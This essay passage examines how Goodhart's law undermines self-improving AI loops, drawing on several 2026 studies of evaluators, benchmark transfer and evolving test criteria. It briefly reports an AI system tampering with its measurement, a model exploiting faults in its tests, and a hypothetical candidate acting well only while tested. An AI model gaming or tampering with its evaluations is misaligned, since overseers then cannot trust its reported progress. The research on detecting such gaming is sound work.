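*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the measured score is the true score plus a random error. If candidates' true gains and the test's errors each average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, a candidate with a measured gain of 6 points has an expected true gain of only 3. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to correct, since the gate can allow for the expected error, in this example by halving every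 measured gain. The correction doesn't change the order of the candidates, so a gate that omits it overestimates its progress but still picks the candidate with the highest expected true gain.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which the measure worked. Suppose early versions that change fewer lines of code introduce fewer new faults, so the gate favours short repairs. This works while repairs are between 5 and 50 lines long. A later candidate passes with one-line repairs that hide the error message without fixing the fault.

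*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a change raises a measure without improving the quality it normally indicates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model that scores answers may learn to favor length, and selecting by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Careful versions of a repair system may likewise write many tests. If the proposer adds an instruction to write twenty tests for every repair, the number of tests rises, but the system may be no more careful. Tampering with the measurement, as one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did, is also causal Goodhart.

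*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. A candidate that wanted to be adopted could work carefully during the test and differently afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this from the models of 2022, and warned that its results might not apply to models capable of such behavior. METR has since caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting faults in its tests, though a model can do that without any aim beyond the task.

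Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces the first problem but not the other three. A larger test that counts lines of code will still favour the one-line repairs.

The harm from selection also depends on how large the measurement errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the difference depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is useless at real work but has found a fault in the test that adds 40 points to its score. A gate that picks the highest of 10 scores will choose such a candidate about 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 candidates, this rises to about 63 per cent, so a wider search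 makes the result worse.

### A loop that gets worse with every update

Repeatedly accepting new versions can lower the true score even without noise, cheating or an unusual candidate. Moser and colleagues prove this with a gate that perfectly measures what each candidate can do within a time limit. The following version of their construction has six tasks. The true score is the number of tasks a system completes correctly, however long it takes. The timed score counts only those it completes correctly within the limit.

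| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Tasks 1 to 6 | None | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | Task 1 | Tasks 2 to 5 | Task 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | Tasks 1 and 2 | Tasks 3 and 4 | Tasks 5 and 6 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | Tasks 1 to 3 | None | Tasks 4 to 6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another. The timed score reflects only the speedup, because the broken task already counted as a failure under the time limit. The gate therefore accepts all three updates, and the timed score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3.

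The same pattern works for any even number of tasks, $n = 2k$. After $i$ updates, the system completes $i$ tasks quickly and $n - 2i$ slowly, so the timed score is $i$ and the true score is

$$i + (n - 2i) = n - i$$

After $k$ updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to $k$ and the true score has fallen from $2k$ to $k$.

Whether this counts as a decline depends on the true score. A user who needs every answer within the time limit would prefer the last version, because it completes three tasks in time and the original completes none. The example shows what goes wrong when the limit exists only for the examiner's convenience.

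Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the test with a longer one. If the short limit is ten minutes and the slow answers take eleven, a twenty-minute test will reveal the loss. After the third update, the longer test shows that the system solves one task fewer than the previous version and three fewer than the original. It would still miss answers that take an hour. Moser and colleagues do not establish how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

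### What happened when a system chose its own improvements

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let the language model Qwen3.8-27B improve both itself and its harness. The initial harness could do little more than run commands and summarise its own history. Each run had up to ten three-hour rounds, in which the system could rewrite the harness, create training data and retrain the model. Every accepted version carried out the next round.

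In one run, the system chose what to improve. In three others, the researchers asked it to improve its reasoning, its use of knowledge, or its "agentic" ability (completing multi-step tasks with tools). The system saw no benchmark scores in these four runs. The researchers measured the results on science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2026), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The table gives the percentage scores and their simple average.

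| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME | Terminal-Bench | SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before improvement | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 | 53.2 |
| System's own choice | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 | 52.3 |
| Agentic ability | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 | 58.7 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 53.3 |

In the knowledge run, a change to the harness first raised the SimpleQA score from 82 to 85 per cent. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and retrained its model on them, which raised the score to 88. Over the same run, the science score fell by 12 points. The average hardly changed, so it doesn't show this trade-off.

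The stated goal poorly predicted which abilities improved. The mathematics score rose by 17 points under the agentic goal and 13 under the knowledge goal, but did not rise under the reasoning goal. Of 89 command-line tasks, the agentic goal raised the number completed only from 11 to 13.

The goal guided what the system tried, but the program that accepted new versions checked only that they were valid and would run, so selection by score did not cause these changes. The system also had instructions to preserve its other abilities, yet all four final versions got worse on at least one test. A rule against any drop in score would have rejected all four, while a rule based on the average score would have accepted three.

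In another three runs, Qu and colleagues named a benchmark as the target and let the system request its scores. The system reached 60.0 per cent on AIME and 18.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Its SimpleQA score fell from 82.0 to 65.6 per cent, even though SimpleQA was the target. A gate that compared SimpleQA scores would have kept the original version. Letting a system see its scores does not ensure progress unless a person or rule uses them to reject worse versions.

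#### How strong the evidence is

Each result appears to come from a single run, so another run with the same goal might end differently. The tests also vary in size, and AIME has only 30 questions, so the rise from 53.3 to 70.0 per cent is a gain of five correct answers. Suppose the new version solved seven questions that the old one had missed and failed two that the old one had solved. If each of those nine questions were equally likely to favour either version, the new version would do at least this well about 9 per cent of the time.

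Qu and colleagues report averages over three trials of each question for AIME, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. However, every score in their main results for these tests corresponds to a whole number of questions, such as 21 out of 30. Averages over three trials would usually include thirds of a question, so the scores may be based on less data than the paper describes.

The fall in science is harder to attribute to luck, since it is 24 of 198 questions. Even if the two versions disagreed on 80 questions, chance would produce such a gap less than 1 per cent of the time. It remains uncertain whether the knowledge goal caused the fall.

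Other runs, in which a stronger model made the changes from outside, are inconclusive on this point. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the SimpleQA score to 86.6 per cent and lowered the science score to 56.6 per cent when given the knowledge goal, but it lowered the science score under the other three goals too. GPT-6 Astra left the SimpleQA score unchanged under the knowledge goal and raised the science score slightly.

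### How far the gains carry over

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer across six mainly text-based games. It tested three methods that improve an agent without retraining its model. ACE maintains a playbook of advice, AHE revises the prompt, tools and harness, and HyperAgents edits the agent's code. After each game, the method revised the agent. If the method proposed several candidates, they all replayed the same instance of the game, and the method used the results to choose among them.

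The table shows how many of the 18 pairs of method and game (three methods, six games) improved on each kind of test. Only HyperAgents was run on the last test, in eight combinations of training game and test game.

| Test | Better | Same or worse |
|---|---|---|
| The same instances, replayed later | 10 | 8 |
| New instances at the same difficulty | 16 | 2 |
| Harder instances | 14 | 4 |
| A different game that needs the same main ability | 9 | 9 |
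| A game that needs a different main ability | 5 | 3 |

Agents did worse on instances they had already played than on new ones, but the two tests have different starting points. The replay test compares an agent with the version that first played the instance, and that version had often learned from earlier games. The test on new instances compares the final agent with the untrained one. The eight losses therefore show that later changes undid some earlier progress, not that the agents ended up worse than when they started.

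Some of the transfer was large. After training on the game Combat, HyperAgents scored 1.191 on another game, Farm, slightly more than the 1.179 it scored after training on Farm itself. Some transfer worked in only one direction. Training on the game Hero improved all three methods at Sweepmine, but training on Sweepmine made all three slightly worse at Hero. Some of these results are fragile because two of the games had only five test tasks each.

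Most of the lessons the methods kept were specific to one game. Only 8 per cent of AHE's applied more widely, compared with 14 per cent of ACE's and 37 per cent of HyperAgents'. About 61 per cent of all lessons concerned reasoning and 11 per cent exploration. Xu and colleagues suggest that the methods mostly repair problems they have seen instead of looking for alternatives. Such a loop may become good at avoiding its past mistakes without getting better at finding new approaches.

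Results on less artificial tasks are also mixed. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses test tasks in research, programming and office work that share at least one useful procedure with the training tasks. Procedures that the researchers curated helped agents in all four of the benchmark's fields. None of the three automatic methods tested improved performance in every setting, and sometimes the saved experience made it worse.

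### Whether a test is a ceiling

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues claim in a blog post that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". A loop keeps only versions that score higher, so it can't choose between candidates once they all get full marks. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly claims that self-improvement can enter only fields where somebody can check the results. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) adds that a benchmark can change what researchers mean by an ability. They may then stop noticing whatever the benchmark leaves out, which creates a "structural ceiling" on what they recognise as progress.

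The claim is right about selection, but a version with full marks may still be able to do more than the test requires. Suppose the test is adding three-digit numbers. One candidate has memorised all the answers, and another has learned the general method and can also add ten-digit numbers. Both get the same score, so the gate treats them the same, and which kind the loop ends up with depends on what the proposer tends to produce.

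Several results count against a strict ceiling, including the transfer between games in SelfImprove-Bench and the transfer from mathematical training to other subjects. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the paper that the blog post describes, reports another. In one experiment, a system designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the search scored it only on how well the robot learned to walk. The researchers then asked it to design rewards for jumping. Three of five searches produced a robot that jumped when the walking test stayed the same throughout, and all five did when the researchers gradually added a larger obstacle to the walking task.

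Changing the test may have helped, but five searches of each kind are too few to be sure. If two of the ten searches were going to fail whichever test was used, both would be in the fixed-test group about 22 per cent of the time. The three successes with the fixed test still show that ability can go beyond what the test measures.

Iacob and colleagues also report that their searches with a fixed evaluator stalled. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best agent from such a search passed 75.0 per cent of held-out tasks. A search that also used an evolving code reviewer reached 82.1 per cent. This is evidence that better feedback helps. The first search had not reached the test's ceiling, because a quarter of the tasks remained unsolved and a better agent could still have scored higher.

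### Broader, renewed and hidden tests

A broader test protects an ability only if losing it lowers the score by more than the system gains elsewhere. In the ten-minute example, the designer might give one point per minute of repair and half a point per minute of explanation. The system would still score highest by spending all ten minutes on the repair. A rule that every explanation must get at least two minutes would prevent this. Such minimum requirements are more reliable than a small weight in an average, but the designer has to know which abilities need them.

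Renewing the tasks makes it harder for a system to succeed by learning one case. Xu and colleagues trained HyperAgents on the game Combat, using either one repeated instance or new instances of medium difficulty. On held-out medium instances, the agent trained on one instance scored 0.772 and the agent trained on new ones scored 1.433. The gap was larger on hard instances, where they scored 0.507 and 1.314. Renewal does not always help, because on Hero, training on one instance gave slightly better results at medium difficulty, though worse results on hard instances. Increasing the difficulty during training led to a lower score on hard Combat instances than keeping it at medium.

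A system that renews its own tests may not keep them varied. Chen and colleagues describe loops in which one model sets problems for another and gradually settles on the narrow range that earns the most reward. They also warn that a model that judges its own work tends to repeat the mistakes it made in producing it.

Hidden tasks prevent a candidate from fitting particular questions, but they do not change which abilities the test measures. If all the hidden tasks are software repairs, a candidate can still pass after becoming worse at explaining. An occasional hidden test of explanations can reveal that loss. If the gate starts rejecting candidates that do poorly on this test, the test becomes part of the criterion, and losses can shift to abilities that remain unmeasured.

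Language models that act as judges need further protection, because a proposer can learn what persuades them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of attempts to improve such a judge. Changing the content of its instructions in rounds two to five did not help, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which it wrote its output. The paper recommends using the judge alongside fixed automatic checks, any of which can reject a change that the judge has approved. These checks limit the damage from a persuasive but broken candidate, but they cannot assess every quality that the judge can.

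### When the system can change its own criterion

A fixed criterion eventually stops distinguishing between candidates, which is a reason to let the system revise it. But the system may revise it in favour of what it already does well, and even small revisions can change which candidate wins. In the earlier example, candidate B wins when mathematics has a one-third weight. If the system raises that weight by 0.05 in each of three rounds, the weight reaches 0.48 and candidate A wins, although neither candidate has changed.

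If a system must use its current criterion to judge any replacement, as in the theory of agents that keep their goals, it can't suddenly switch to a rule that gives everything full marks. The criterion may still drift gradually if the system accepts small differences, because each new criterion only has to resemble the one before.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, the system that Iacob and colleagues built, allows changes to the evaluator but ties them to something fixed. It works as follows:

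1. The search runs in stages. During each stage, one evaluator judges all the agents and does not change.
2. The system also develops rival evaluators and tests them on the *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For reviewers of scientific papers, the anchor consists of past decisions to accept or reject.
3. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces the evaluator only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on the anchor is higher.
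4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never compares scores from different judges.

The cautious estimate is a value that the evaluator's true accuracy probably exceeds. An evaluator that judges 80 of 100 examples correctly gets an estimate of about 0.73. A possible replacement that judges 9 of 10 examples correctly gets only 0.64, because a result from so few examples could easily be misleading. The system therefore keeps the old evaluator.

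This method let the system work on tasks with no automatic test, such as writing scientific papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of the papers by one of its writing agents, compared with 21.8 per cent for an agent from a search that cost about the same but used a fixed reviewer. The result is weak evidence about quality because no human read the papers and the reviewers disagreed widely. One accepted 81 per cent of the first agent's papers, while another accepted 2 per cent.

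On mathematical proofs, the best agent from the search averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system with human-written rules. This lead disappeared when the researchers removed their own grader from the panel.

The researchers also used the changing criterion to correct a bias. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. They collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80 per cent of the decisions in the anchor. People had to notice the bias and decide that it was a fault, since the lenient reviewer agreed with slightly more of those decisions and would have ranked higher on the anchor alone.

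Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor also limits the evaluators, because it can reward only the qualities that its examples capture. If past referees undervalued clear writing, an evaluator that matches their decisions better may undervalue it too. Correcting this requires new examples from people who judge papers differently, or an additional objective like the one against bias. Either would change the criterion, and the old anchor could not be used to show that the change was an improvement.
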